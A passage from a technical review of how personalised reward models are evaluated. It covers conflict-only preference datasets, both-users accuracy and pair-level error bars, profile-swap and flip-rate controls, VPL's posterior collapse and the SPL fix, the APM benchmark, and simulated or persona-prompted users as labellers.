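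On UF-P-2, only MRM and P-TTT are far above 50%. Adding context pairs for in-context learning raised accuracy on the training data to 97% with Qwen and almost 100% with Llama, but hardly any of this gain carried over to new prompts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models used shortcuts in the context pairs, such as the questions a user had asked before, to memorise the training labels without learning the user's preference.

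P-TTT leads MRM by 5.85 points on UF-P-2 with Qwen. The reported variation between training runs is only about half a point for either method, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from the small test set. If the two methods had been scored on separate samples of this size, the standard error of their difference would be roughly 2 to 3 points, depending on how correlated the errors on a pair's two labels are. Both methods judged the same pairs, which probably makes the comparison more precise, and P-TTT also leads with Llama. The ranking of these two is therefore fairly credible, but the one- or two-point differences among the weaker methods are not.

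In-Place TTT scores about 50% on UF-P-2, the same as the ordinary reward model, but more than 5 points below it on UF-P-4. Knowing what most users like doesn't improve accuracy on UF-P-2, so losing that knowledge doesn't lower a method's score there.

Two stripped-down versions of P-TTT show the same thing. One updated the weights at every word instead of once per response. It scored 59.50% on UF-P-2, so it had learned something about the users, but only 50.24% on UF-P-4, 8 points below the ordinary model. The other still updated once per response, but its updates were trained to predict text. It scored 50.12% on UF-P-2 and 58.19% on UF-P-4, almost the same as the ordinary model on both sets.

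Barreto and colleagues tested their reward-features model on UF-P-4 in 2025, using the exact data that Poddar and colleagues released. They first trained the model on all four users and set aside 250 examples for adaptation. Then they discarded one user's weights and fitted new ones to between two and eight of these examples. They repeated this for every user, every number of examples and five random seeds. The average accuracy was 61.61%, compared with 61.49% for VPL. Because the procedure is an approximation of the one used for VPL, they conclude only that the two methods perform comparably.

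These results are not directly comparable with P-TTT's 64%. The ordinary reward model scored 53.48% in Poddar and colleagues' experiments but 58.35% in those of Wang and colleagues, who used different base models and a version of UF-P-4 with fewer labels. Over those baselines, VPL gained 8 points in 2024 and P-TTT gained about 6 in 2026.

Scores on UF-P-2 are easier to compare because the user-blind baseline is 50% in any properly filtered version. The best score from 2026 is within a point of what Poddar and colleagues reported for VPL two years earlier, but VPL scored only about 50% when Wang and colleagues reran it. The test pairs, base models and number of context pairs all differ, so it is unclear whether the field has made progress on this task.

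The scores Choi and colleagues reported in 2025 are not comparable with either set of results, even where the dataset has the same name. Each of their simulated users labelled about 8 pairs in the two-group version and 16 in the four-group version, drawn from a pool of 25,993, and their UF-P-2 includes pairs on which the profiles agree. Their oracle, a reference model with information that the others lack, scored 64.53% on it using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. This is 10 points below VPL's original score on UF-P-2, so the two scores cannot be on the same scale.

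### Disagreement and the spread between methods

Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on three datasets with different amounts of disagreement. They call a comparison controversial if at least one user disagrees with the others, and highly controversial if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority.

P-SOUPS has six simulated users and pairs of responses written to suit opposite preferences. Personal-LLM has eight simulated users, each a public reward model. TL;DR contains five people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The accuracies below are percentages for the largest training set used with each collection.

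| Dataset | Controversial | Highly controversial | User-blind model | Best method | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 100% | 98% | 49 | 86 | 37 points |
| Personal-LLM | 87% | 16% | 74 | 88 | 14 points |
| TL;DR | 49% | 27% | 64 | 68 | 4 points |

The shared model trained on both an individual and a generic loss performs best on all three. Its lead over the user-blind model grows with the share of controversial comparisons. At smaller training sizes, the lead of whichever method is best grows in the same way, so the pattern does not depend on having a lot of data.

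Dong and colleagues report that differences between methods can reach 36% when users strongly disagree. That figure matches the gap on P-SOUPS between the best method and a model that only received a user ID before the prompt, which scored 50%. However, whether the spread between the best and worst methods grows with disagreement depends on which methods are included. The method that retrieves similar past choices scored about 50% on every dataset, and including it makes the spread nearly as large on Personal-LLM (37 points) as on P-SOUPS (38 points). Among the methods trained on the preference data, the spread is 9 points on TL;DR, 16 on Personal-LLM and 37 on P-SOUPS.

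The order of the datasets also depends on how one measures disagreement. Personal-LLM has far more controversial comparisons than TL;DR, but fewer highly controversial ones. On about 71% of its comparisons, only one or two of the eight users dissent, and the same user may often be among them. One of the eight agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, and the user-blind model predicted that user's choices with 35% accuracy. A separate model trained on this user's data reached 71%, while the shared model that did best on average reached 57%. Personalisation can therefore improve accuracy substantially when a few users have consistently unusual preferences, even if most votes are lopsided.

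On TL;DR, personalisation could not have helped much. The majority's choice predicts each person's choices more than 80% of the time, but the user-blind model scored only 64%. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to predict which summary most people prefer, and knowing the individual would not fix that.

These three datasets differ in much more than disagreement. Two use simulated users, whose choices follow fixed rules and are perfectly consistent. The people who labeled TL;DR may have chosen differently on another day, and Dong and colleagues estimate that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9, which would limit the accuracy of any model. The datasets also cover different tasks, and the largest training sets ranged from 35,000 examples for TL;DR to 100,000 for Personal-LLM. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 37-point lead on P-SOUPS comes from disagreement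 and how much comes from cleaner labels or more obvious differences between the responses.

A better test varies the disagreement within one dataset. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) does this with PersonalLLM (the same collection as Personal-LLM), where one parameter controls how alike the simulated users are. The paper compares an ordinary reward model with five personalised methods, including its own, VRF. VRF's lead over the ordinary model grew from 1.9 points when the users were nearly uniform (96.6% against 94.7%) to 4.0 points at the intermediate setting and 4.9 points when they were most diverse (95.3% against 90.4%). The spread among the five personalised methods also grew, from 5.0 to 7.8 to 8.7 points.

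Even at the most diverse setting, the user-blind model was right nine times out of ten. By the limit derived earlier, two randomly chosen users would disagree on at most about 19% of these comparisons. If VRF's 4.9-point lead on the mixed set came entirely from those comparisons, its lead on them alone would be at least 25 points. The other four personalised methods all scored below the user-blind model at this setting. On a mixed set, this could mean either that they failed to learn the users' preferences or that they learned them but became worse at judging the pairs on which users agree.

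The three papers that use this collection also report very different scores for a user-blind model. Lee and colleagues report about 90% with their most diverse users, Dong and colleagues report 74%, and Wang and colleagues, who sampled different users and pairs, report 49% to 50%. P-TTT's score of 62% on this data would be poor on Lee and colleagues' version but good on Wang and colleagues' version.

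## Scoring a model and checking that it uses the profile

Average accuracy on a conflict-only set counts each label separately, so it doesn't show how many pairs a model gets right for both users. Suppose a model predicts Ruth's and Jonas's choices on 100 conflicting pairs and is right about both users on 60 pairs, one on 30, and neither on 10. It gets 150 of 200 labels right, or 75%. Another model that is right about both users on 50 pairs and only one on the other 50 also scores 75%, although it does no better than a user-blind model on half of the pairs.

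Both-users accuracy is the share of conflicting pairs on which a model correctly predicts both users' opposite choices. The model with the 60-30-10 split scores 60%, and the other scores 50%. A user-blind model scores zero because it gives both users the same answer.

Let *f*₂, *f*₁ and *f*₀ be the shares of pairs on which a model is right about two users, one user and no users. The average accuracy *a* is *f*₂ + *f*₁/2, and because the three shares add up to 1,

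$$a-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{f_2-f_0}{2}$$

Average accuracy *a* therefore depends only on the difference *f*₂ − *f*₀, and both-users accuracy can be anywhere between 2*a* − 1 and *a*. Poddar and colleagues report an average accuracy of 74.75% for VPL on UF-P-2, so its both-users accuracy could be anywhere from 49.5% to 74.75%.

A model that picked every label by coin toss would have a both-users accuracy of 25%, which is higher than a user-blind model's, so a score of 20% or 30% is not by itself evidence of personalisation. This model would also be wrong about both users on 25% of pairs, so it is best to report the shares of pairs on which a model is right about both users, one user and neither.

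A model can also adjust its scores in the right direction for each user and still get one user's choice wrong. Suppose Ruth chooses A and Jonas chooses B, and let *d*<sub>R</sub> and *d*<sub>J</sub> be the model's score for A minus its score for B, given each user's profile. These gaps have a shared part *m* = (*d*<sub>R</sub> + *d*<sub>J</sub>)/2 and a user-specific part *h* = (*d*<sub>R</sub> − *d*<sub>J</sub>)/2. The model is right about both users only if *h* > |*m*|. With *m* = 1 and *h* = 0.4, the gaps are 1.4 and 0.6, so the model picks A for both because its general preference for A outweighs the effect of the profiles. Counting the pairs with *h* > 0 shows whether a model has learned something about its users, even if the effect is too weak to change its predictions.

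With more than two users, one can apply the measure to every two users who disagree about a pair. If four users split three to one, there are three such combinations, and the dissenter is in all of them. A model that gives everyone the majority's answer therefore scores zero, although its average accuracy is 75%. Both-users accuracy gives UF-P-4 a fixed user-blind baseline, which average accuracy does not provide.

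### Error bars when labels come in twos

The usual standard error of an accuracy score assumes that labels are independent, but the two labels of a conflicting pair depend on each other. A user-blind model scores 50% on any sample of pairs, so its true standard error is zero. The usual formula would give 3.5 percentage points for 200 labels.

The remedy is to treat the pair as the unit. Each pair gets a score of 1, ½ or 0, which is the share of its two labels that the model predicts correctly. For *n* pairs, the standard error of the average is then

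$$\sqrt{\frac{f_2+f_1/4-a^2}{n}}$$

The table compares the two calculations for 100 pairs.

| Pairs right for two, one, no users | Average accuracy | Both-users accuracy | Standard error, 200 separate labels | Standard error, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 100, 0 | 50% | 0% | 3.5 points | 0 points |
| 50, 50, 0 | 75% | 50% | 3.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 60, 30, 10 | 75% | 60% | 3.1 points | 3.4 points |
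| 75, 0, 25 | 75% | 75% | 3.1 points | 4.3 points |

Counting labels separately makes the error bar too wide if a model's errors tend to fall on different pairs, and too narrow if they tend to fall on the same ones. For P-TTT's 75.40% on the 416 test pairs of UF-P-2, the correct standard error lies between 1.2 and 2.1 points. Narrowing that range would require the three shares.

To compare two models, a developer should subtract their scores pair by pair and compute the standard error of the differences. If several pairs come from one prompt, the developer should treat the prompt as the unit of analysis, because those pairs may share a response.

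### Withholding, exchanging and reversing the profile

A good score on a conflict-only set is convincing only if it depends on the right user's profile. The simplest control is to withhold the profile. If a two-user set includes both users' labels for every pair, any model must then score 50%, apart from ties, so a higher score points to a fault in the data.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in the released code of LoRe, an earlier personalisation method. The code stored each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks to the latter. A model could pick the chosen response by its punctuation, and accuracy was about 98%. After the team corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59%. The same fault would be easy to spot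 in a conflict-only set, because a model given no user profile would score close to 100%.

On a mixed set, the drop in accuracy when the profile is removed indicates how much the profile contributes. But a model trained only with context pairs may behave erratically without them, so a separate model trained without user information is a fairer baseline.

Another control is to give the model a different user's profile. On a complete two-user conflict-only set, the original score determines the result. If the model is given Ruth's profile and scored on Jonas's choices, it is right about Jonas exactly when it would have been wrong about Ruth, so a score of 75% becomes 25%. Any other result means that the evaluation code has a mistake or that the context pairs changed between the two runs. The control is more informative with many users, or when the data include only one user's choice per pair.

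The third control reverses all of a user's past choices but leaves the prompts and responses unchanged. Two users' histories may differ in topic as well as taste, so a model could recognise a user by the questions they asked. A model that ignores the choices will give the same predictions after the reversal.

Wang and colleagues used such reversals to test models that receive the context pairs in their prompt. They measured the flip rate, the share of initially correct predictions that change when the past choices are reversed. It averaged 14.05% over three datasets and two base models, compared with 77.81% for P-TTT. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels raised Qwen's flip rate on UF-P-2 from 6.83% to 8.98% but lowered it on UF-P-4 from 20.82% to 8.17%.

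Reversing every choice in a user's history can produce a history that fits no user in the dataset. For example, if a user once preferred a sound answer to a garbled one, the reversed choice describes someone who likes garbled answers. Wang and colleagues therefore selected which choices to reverse, sometimes leaving others unchanged. They kept a reversed history only if it matched at least one possible user and every matching user would make the opposite choice on the target pair.

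On UF-P-2, where all context pairs are conflicting, reversing the helpfulness user's choices produces exactly the honesty user's choices. A correct prediction that flips is therefore correct for both users, and

$$\text{both-users accuracy} = \text{average accuracy} \times \text{flip rate}$$

For in-context learning with Qwen, this gives 53.33% × 6.83%, or about 4%. The two figures cannot come from exactly the same predictions, because an average accuracy of 53.33% requires a both-users accuracy of at least 6.7%. But accuracy varied by about two points between training runs, and both 4% and 6.7% are very low. If P-TTT's average flip rate also held on UF-P-2, its 75.40% average accuracy there would correspond to a both-users accuracy of about 59%, close to the 60-30-10 example.

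P-TTT's flip rate is below 100% because reversing the past choices turns *h* into −*h* but does not change *m*. The prediction stays the same whenever the model's general preference is stronger than its adjustment for the user.

Poddar and colleagues tried a milder version, flipping some of the context labels at random. VPL still beat the user-blind models with 25% of the labels flipped. At 50%, when the labels carry no information about the user, it did only as well as an ordinary reward model. A model that relies on the labels should behave this way. Longer contexts made VPL more accurate even with noisy labels.

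### Personal, other-user and global scores

Eldagla and colleagues turned the exchange of profiles into a standard comparison. In their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, a frozen reward model converts a prompt and response into a vector *e(x, y)*, and the reward for user *u* is

$$r_u(x,y)=e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

The columns of *V* are a few directions in the vector space that all users share. The weights *w̄* represent what the population has in common, and *δ<sub>u</sub>* represents how user *u* differs from it. Setting every *δ<sub>u</sub>* to zero leaves a user-blind model.

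Each user's held-out pairs are scored in three ways: with a direction fitted to that user ("personal"), with one fitted to a randomly chosen other user ("other-user"), and with a single direction fitted to everybody ("global"). If the personal score is higher than the other-user score, the profile contains something specific to its owner. If it is also higher than the global score, the profile is worth using. A personal direction may score no higher than the global one even when tastes differ, because it is fitted to much less data.

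To check that the comparison can detect personal preferences, the team invented 60 users with different tastes, all judging the same pool of 1,200 responses. They also planted a preference in PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings, by altering the vectors so that two groups of users had opposite tastes. The table gives accuracies in per cent. In the PRISM rows, the planted preference runs along a random direction, and its strength is measured relative to the typical difference between two responses.

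| Data | Personal | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Invented users | 91.05 | 52.20 |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 54.20 | 57.29 |
| PRISM, planted preference of strength 0.5 | 87.66 | 57.29 |
| PRISM, planted preference of strength 4 | 89.84 | 53.15 |

For the invented users, the personal score was 33 points above the other-user score on this split of the data and averaged 40 points above it over four random seeds. The difference was about zero on the unaltered PRISM data and on Community Alignment, another collection of real people's choices. Removing the individual terms *δ<sub>u</sub>* on Community Alignment changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. When the team fitted *δ<sub>u</sub>* to five choices from each of 60 new users, accuracy fell from 66.64% to 65.40%.

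With planted preferences, the method could find strong, simple differences between users from as few as 15 pairs per user. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it might still miss weaker preferences or ones that the frozen reward model's vectors represent differently. Both real collections also mix pairs that divide people with pairs that don't. If few of the test pairs divide people, even a useful profile would barely change the average.

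### How VPL's encoder can ignore the user

Kim and Kim plotted VPL's hidden vector *z* for many users to show posterior collapse, in which the model stops using *z*. The two user groups formed separate clusters on Pets, but all users fell into a single cluster on UF-P-2 and UF-P-4.

Kim and Kim suggest that the reward network learns to ignore *z* partly because the encoder has to compress several long texts into one small vector, and its output is unreliable early in training. Once the network can predict choices without *z*, encoding information about the user no longer improves the predictions, and the encoder can reduce the penalty term in VPL's objective to zero by producing the same standard distribution for every user. Kim and Kim observed this during training, as the encoder's means and log-variances drifted towards zero. Replacing *z* with random noise then made almost no difference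 to how well the model predicted the users' choices.

Kim and Kim's most direct evidence comes from a test on Pets with a swapped user, an invented user who makes the opposite choice on every context pair. The encoder should give the real user and the swapped user different means, *μ* and *μ*<sub>swap</sub>, because their tastes are opposite. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base model, *μ*<sub>swap</sub> settled close to −*μ*, and the variance was the same for both users. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the two users' means and variances became practically identical, so the encoder was ignoring which response the user had chosen.

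Kim and Kim's remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), makes the mirrored pattern of the healthy encoder part of the training objective. It adds a loss that compares the real and the swapped user:

$$\frac{1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})}{2}+\eta\,\frac{1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})}{2}$$

Here *ℓ* is the logarithm of the variance, η is a weight, and cos is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The loss is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the log-variances point in the same direction. The first term reaches its maximum of 1 when the encoder gives both users the same nonzero mean.

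SPL also reshapes the bell-shaped distribution of *z* into a more flexible one, in a series of steps that each shift and rescale the vector. To guide these steps, the encoder produces an extra vector *c*, which SPL splits into a part that changes sign for the swapped user, (*c* − *c*<sub>swap</sub>)/2, and a part that stays the same, (*c* + *c*<sub>swap</sub>)/2. SPL uses only the first part to control the shift and only the second to control the rescaling, which keeps information about the user's choices separate from information about the questions. Finally, SPL uses *z* to scale and shift each entry of the response's embedding, instead of just placing *z* alongside it, so *z* can have more influence when the context contains a lot of information about the user and less when it contains little.

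The table gives Kim and Kim's accuracies in per cent, with Llama 3.2 3B and then Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Pets | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 57.48 / 60.74 | 62.25 / 62.59 | 57.07 / 57.40 |
| VPL | 99.67 / 75.33 | 62.37 / 62.66 | 57.03 / 57.14 |
| SPL | 100 / 100 | 63.28 / 63.71 | 61.56 / 62.21 |

SPL scores about 5 points higher than VPL on UF-P-4, but only about 1 point higher on UF-P-2. The ordinary model scores 62% on UF-P-2, but it would have to score 50% if the set contained only pairs on which the two users disagree, with both users' labels for each pair. Kim and Kim's version therefore probably contains some pairs on which the users agree, or more labels from one user than from the other. If it has both users' labels for every pair, they can disagree on at most about three-quarters of the pairs.

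Kim and Kim also counted active units, the entries of *z* whose mean varies noticeably from one user's context to another's. On UF-P-4, VPL had none, while between 77% and 96% of SPL's units were active at the three penalty weights they tried. But active units don't prove that a model personalises. On UF-P-2, at the middle penalty weight, about 90% of VPL's units were active, yet it was no more accurate than the ordinary model. The mean may have varied with the topics of the context pairs rather than with the user's choices, and counting active units cannot separate the two. The swapped-user test can, because it changes the choices and keeps the topics the same.

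Removing parts of SPL showed that the reshaping steps matter most. With the 8B model on UF-P-4, every version without them had no active units and about 57% accuracy. The steps alone gave 59.10%, and adding the swap loss raised this to 62.14%, almost the score of the full method. With the 3B model on UF-P-4, SPL's lead over the ordinary model shrank from 4.5 points to about 1 point when each user had only two to four context pairs.

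Swapping the user is also a weaker test of SPL, because the swap loss trains the encoder to produce opposite means. A model trained this way passes only if the swap also changes its final predictions. Kim and Kim do not report a flip rate, and in Wang and colleagues' rerun, SPL stayed within 3 points of the user-blind model on both datasets.

### A hard target set with easy context pairs

A conflict-only set makes the target pairs harder, but filtering the context pairs too makes the user easier to identify. UF-P-2 filters both, so every context pair separates the helpfulness user from the honesty user, and one choice is in principle enough to tell which user made it.

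Ordinary histories are much less informative. About 6% of pairs in the unfiltered UltraFeedback data are conflicting, so a context of eight random pairs would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.94⁸) of including at least one. A model that identified the user perfectly whenever the context included a conflicting pair, and otherwise guessed, would score about 70% on the conflict-only targets. The context would need 49 random pairs to have a 95% chance of including at least one conflicting pair.

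The contexts in Pets seem to be just as selective. Poddar and colleagues describe them as one to four randomly sampled comparisons by the same user. In the Divergent version, these can only compare dogs with cats. In the Full version, four comparisons drawn at random from the six kinds, with equal odds, would include no dog-and-cat pair 48% of the time. The model would then have to guess on the targets where the groups disagree. Its accuracy could not exceed about 96% if the groups were equal in size, or 97.5% if it always guessed the preference of the larger group found earlier. VPL scored 100%, so practically every context must have included a dog-and-cat comparison.

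Poddar and colleagues also drew the context questions from a small fixed pool, with 100 pairs for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. They compare this to a survey in which each new user answers two to eight known questions. A company could run such a survey, but the test provides little evidence about learning from ordinary conversations, a limitation Poddar and colleagues acknowledge. With a small pool, a model can also memorise how each type of user answers each question. It can then recognise the honesty user without any notion of honesty, although it still needs one to judge new target pairs.

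A more complete evaluation would score the model twice on the same conflicting target pairs, once with informative questions it has never seen as context and once with a random sample of the user's past choices.

### Arbitrary Preference Mappings

Conflict filtering pairs every choice with its opposite, so all models that ignore the user get the same score. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) achieve something similar in their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping (*APM*), by randomising what users like. The benchmark tests systems that write responses, so there is no fixed pair of responses to filter.

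They were responding to the tendency of language models, when used as judges, to reward the appearance of personalisation. When they told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, a judge's rating of how personalised its responses were rose from 0.81 to 1.78.

APM describes each user by attributes that show in how they write, such as enthusiasm, and each response by principles, such as persuasiveness. A user's attributes form a list **a**<sub>u</sub> with entries of 1, −1 or 0, where −1 stands for the opposite trait. A random matrix **C** converts attributes into preferences, and the reward for a response *y* is

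$$r=\sum_j (\mathbf{C}\mathbf{a}_u)_j\,J_j(y)$$

where *J<sub>j</sub>(y)* is a judge's score for how strongly the response shows principle *j*. In one draw of **C**, enthusiastic users like persuasive responses, and in another they dislike them. A response that scores 8 for persuasiveness might earn such a user's reward of 8 in the first case and −8 in the second.

Spohn and colleagues prove that a system that ignores the user's history has an expected reward of zero under two assumptions: every entry of **C** averages zero over the random draws, and **C** is independent of the user's attributes, the prompt and the response. The expected reward is then a sum of terms of the form

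$$\mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\cdot\mathbb{E}[a_{u,i}\,J_j(y)]$$

and the first factor is always zero. The judge may favour long or formal responses as much as it likes, because this bias only affects the second factor. If **Ca**<sub>u</sub> and −**Ca**<sub>u</sub> are also equally likely, the system wins exactly half of its comparisons.

The independence assumption can fail if developers tune a user-blind system on rewards from a single **C**. If most training users are enthusiastic and **C** makes enthusiastic users like persuasion, the system can learn to be persuasive with everybody. Balancing each attribute with its opposite prevents this. In a conflict-only set, having equal numbers of labels from both users has the same effect.

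The main experiments use ten attributes and ten principles, and each user has one active attribute. A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in the user's style. For each test user, a system receives two conversations but never the user's choices. It has to learn which writing style goes with which preference from 4,000 training users, whose reactions it can query. Spohn and colleagues repeated this for ten random mappings and compared each system's responses with those of the same model without personalisation. The table gives wins divided by losses, excluding ties.

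| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Examples from similar users in the prompt | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Summaries of similar users' preferences in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Routing with the user's true preference | 1.64 | 2.88 |

Routing uses a classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from the history, then adds a matching style instruction to the prompt. It won 64% of the decided comparisons, a win-to-loss ratio of 1.79, while the version that knew the true preference won 74%. The ratio rose to 2.21 with four conversations per user instead of two, so inferring the preference accounts for much of the remaining difficulty. The unpersonalised models had ratios close to 1, as the theory predicts.

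A complete conflict-only set gives a stronger guarantee than APM in one respect, because a user-blind model scores 50% on every pair. In APM, the guarantee holds only on average over mappings, and a single mapping can happen to favour a model's default style. But APM does not need to discard any prompts, and a system cannot score well on it by relying on stereotypes about what enthusiastic people like.

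That also means a system gets no credit for knowing how people's writing relates to their tastes. The judge's biases cancel only for systems whose output doesn't depend on the user. If the judge detects persuasiveness more reliably than some other principle, it can still favour one personalised system over another.

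## Simulated users as the source of the choices

The filter needs two users' choices on the same pair of responses, and people rarely provide them. In PRISM, for example, participants wrote their own prompts and rated the responses to them, so two people practically never judged the same pair. Each participant also made few choices. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 19.5 examples per user in PRISM, compared with 7,645 in its own dataset, Perspective, where GPT-4 makes the choices for written personas. A program can label any pair for any number of simulated users, and can do so again whenever the responses change.

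The program that simulates a user may be a rule that compares ratings, a weighted mix of reward models, or a language model told to choose as a particular person would.

### Rules based on ratings and text features

The simplest simulated user takes two responses' ratings on one quality and returns the response with the higher rating, as the helpfulness and honesty users of UF-P-2 do. Barreto and colleagues built a larger population from 13 features that a program can compute exactly, such as a response's length or its number of adverbs. Each user likes or dislikes each feature, so a user is a list of 13 entries *ω<sub>i</sub>*, each 1 or −1, and chooses A when

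$$\sum_{i=1}^{13}\omega_i\big(\varphi_i(A)-\varphi_i(B)\big)>0$$

where *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the value of feature *i*. This allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different users. The experimenters also set the probability that a user likes a feature, and with it the amount of disagreement.

At a probability of 50%, any user is as likely to occur as one who makes the opposite choice on every pair. Two random users therefore disagree on about half of all pairs, regardless of the responses' content. People agree much more often than that, as the choices in TL;DR showed.

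Simulated users that follow rules are perfectly consistent, so a model tested on them doesn't have to separate lasting tastes from passing ones. They are more useful for controlled experiments, where it helps to know the true preferences, than for predicting how a method will work for people.

### Mixtures of reward models

PersonalLLM, which several of the comparisons above used, comes from Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025). It has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, all from strong language models, so that the choice between them should be a matter of taste more than quality. Ten public reward models score every response, and a user *u* is a list of ten weights that add up to 1:

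$$R_u(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

The user chooses the response with the higher weighted total. Suppose there are only two reward models, and the first scores A 2 points above B while the second scores B 1 point above A. A user who weights them 0.8 and 0.2 chooses A, whose total is 1.4 points higher. If the weights are swapped, B's total is 0.4 points higher and the user chooses B.

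Zollo and colleagues chose not to simulate users by prompting a language model with personas. They consider it reductive, and arguably discriminatory, to infer tastes from race, gender or age, and they wanted to avoid relying on GPT-4, which is expensive and changes over time. Their main technical objection was that personas produce too little variety. In populations of 1,000 simulated users, one response won a majority of the votes on close to 90% of prompts with personas, compared with about half with PersonalLLM's users. At least five of the eight responses were some user's favourite on roughly 30% of prompts with personas and 60% with PersonalLLM's users.

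That comparison puts personas at a slight disadvantage. Zollo and colleagues gave the descriptions to a single reward model, so all 1,000 personas shared that model's underlying preferences. A language model that follows instructions better might have produced more variety.

Simulated users can also be varied without being realistic. To check this, the team had its simulated users answer OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with known answers from the US public. A score of 1 means that the simulated users' answers have the same distribution as the public's. The simulated population scored 0.839, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study, but the margin was sometimes small. For people earning less than $30,000, it scored 0.838, compared with 0.833 for ada, an early OpenAI model. The test also compares whole populations, so it can't show that any simulated user resembles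 a real person, or that two simulated users disagree about chatbot responses as two real people would.

PersonalLLM's users are less varied than their number suggests. If all ten reward models prefer A, so does every user. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter α, and lower values of α concentrate each user's weight on fewer models. The average sum of a user's squared weights is

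$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+10\alpha}$$

which is 0.70 at α = 0.05, the value in the main experiments. A user with a little over 80% of the weight on one model would have about the same sum. Many of the thousand users are therefore close copies of one of the ten reward models.

Barreto and colleagues used no weights and treated each reward model as a user. They found that the models agreed considerably, which they attribute to training on many people's pooled choices, since this makes each model reflect an average. To get enough disagreement, they dropped every pair on which two or fewer of the eight models dissented, leaving only five-to-three and four-to-four splits.

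They suspect that pooling smoothed out some of the differences between people, and that real users would disagree more. That is plausible, but reward models can also disagree for reasons unrelated to taste, such as a different base model or a learned bias toward bullet points. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) call PersonalLLM's preferences "highly artificial" and object that its users are not described in words, which makes it hard to judge whether a response suits them.

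### Language models that choose as a described person

A persona-prompted judge is a language model that receives a description of a person, a prompt and two responses, and returns the response the person would supposedly choose. The description can be a short biography or a list of traits. ELIP, a dataset from Thonet and colleagues, has eight users, one for each combination of three two-way traits: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal. Disagreements between these users are easy to interpret, but Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that such simple profiles may not capture the variety of real preferences.

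Biographies are more detailed but can lead the judge to rely on stereotypes. If a biography mentions a person's job and age but not their tastes, the judge has to infer the tastes from what it associates with such people. For example, it might choose the warm response when simulating a nurse and the terse one when simulating an engineer. A model under test that receives the same biographies and has the same associations will predict both choices correctly, although it has learned nothing about either person.

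*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between simulated users and real people. The study invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models and rate them. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using that person's profile. Its individual judgements matched people's far less well than people's judgements matched their own when repeated. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones and more strongly influenced by the position of a response. If simulated users are too alike, keeping only the comparisons on which they disagree will miss many of the disagreements that people would have.

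Other studies also find that such judges predict individuals poorly. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) reports low and inconsistent agreement with people's actual choices, though when the judge could express uncertainty, agreement exceeded 80% on the two-way choices it was most certain about. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four judges had to predict whether users of a personalised research tool had liked its outputs. The judges saw what the users had seen, plus six labelled examples, but did no better than always answering "liked", which was right two-thirds of the time because there were two liked outputs for each disliked one.

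Agreement between judges can look better than it is. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports that judges gave the same label on 77% of comparisons with personalised prompts, but that Fleiss's κ was only 0.34. This statistic is

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where *P* is the observed agreement and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 65%, which is high because one of the two models under comparison can win most of the time. A conflict filter removes pairs on which every user picks the same winner, so the judges would probably agree less often on the pairs that remain.

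### Changing the judge

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. Their dataset, TutorDuel, contains mathematics questions, each with answers in six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or guiding questions. Given a description of a student, the language model gpt-6-luna chooses between the answers on that student's behalf. They had a second model, TypeSafe Jev, repeat the comparisons.

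Over each student's 24 questions, the two judges gave the same most-preferred style for 79% of 1,050 simulated students, compared with 17% expected by chance. A third of the students each had one of only eight profiles, and the judges agreed on 88% of them. In the other two groups, where every student had a different profile, they agreed on 72% and 77%.

On single comparisons, leaving out ties, the judges chose the same answer 80.7% of the time. A conflicting pair stays conflicting under a new judge only if both students' choices stay the same or both change. If the changes were independent, the probability would be

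$$0.807^2+0.193^2\approx 0.69$$

so about three in ten conflicting pairs would become agreed pairs. The two judges agreed 93.8% of the time where gpt-6-luna was most confident, which would raise the figure to 88%. But only 39% of comparisons were in that category, and requiring it for both students would keep about 15% of pairs if the students' confidence levels were unrelated.

Two of the authors also chose on behalf of the described students in 204 comparisons. They agreed with each other 69.6% of the time, while the judge, gpt-6-luna, agreed with one of them 74.0% of the time and with the other 73.0%. The judge's average agreement with the authors was 3.9 points higher than their agreement with each other, but the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +10, so the judge may be no closer to the authors than they are to each other. The judge picked the authors' answer in 119 of the 142 comparisons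 on which they agreed.

The judge therefore interprets a description about as well as a careful reader. This does not show that actual students would make these choices, since neither author was a student of the kind described and one of them had written the profiles.

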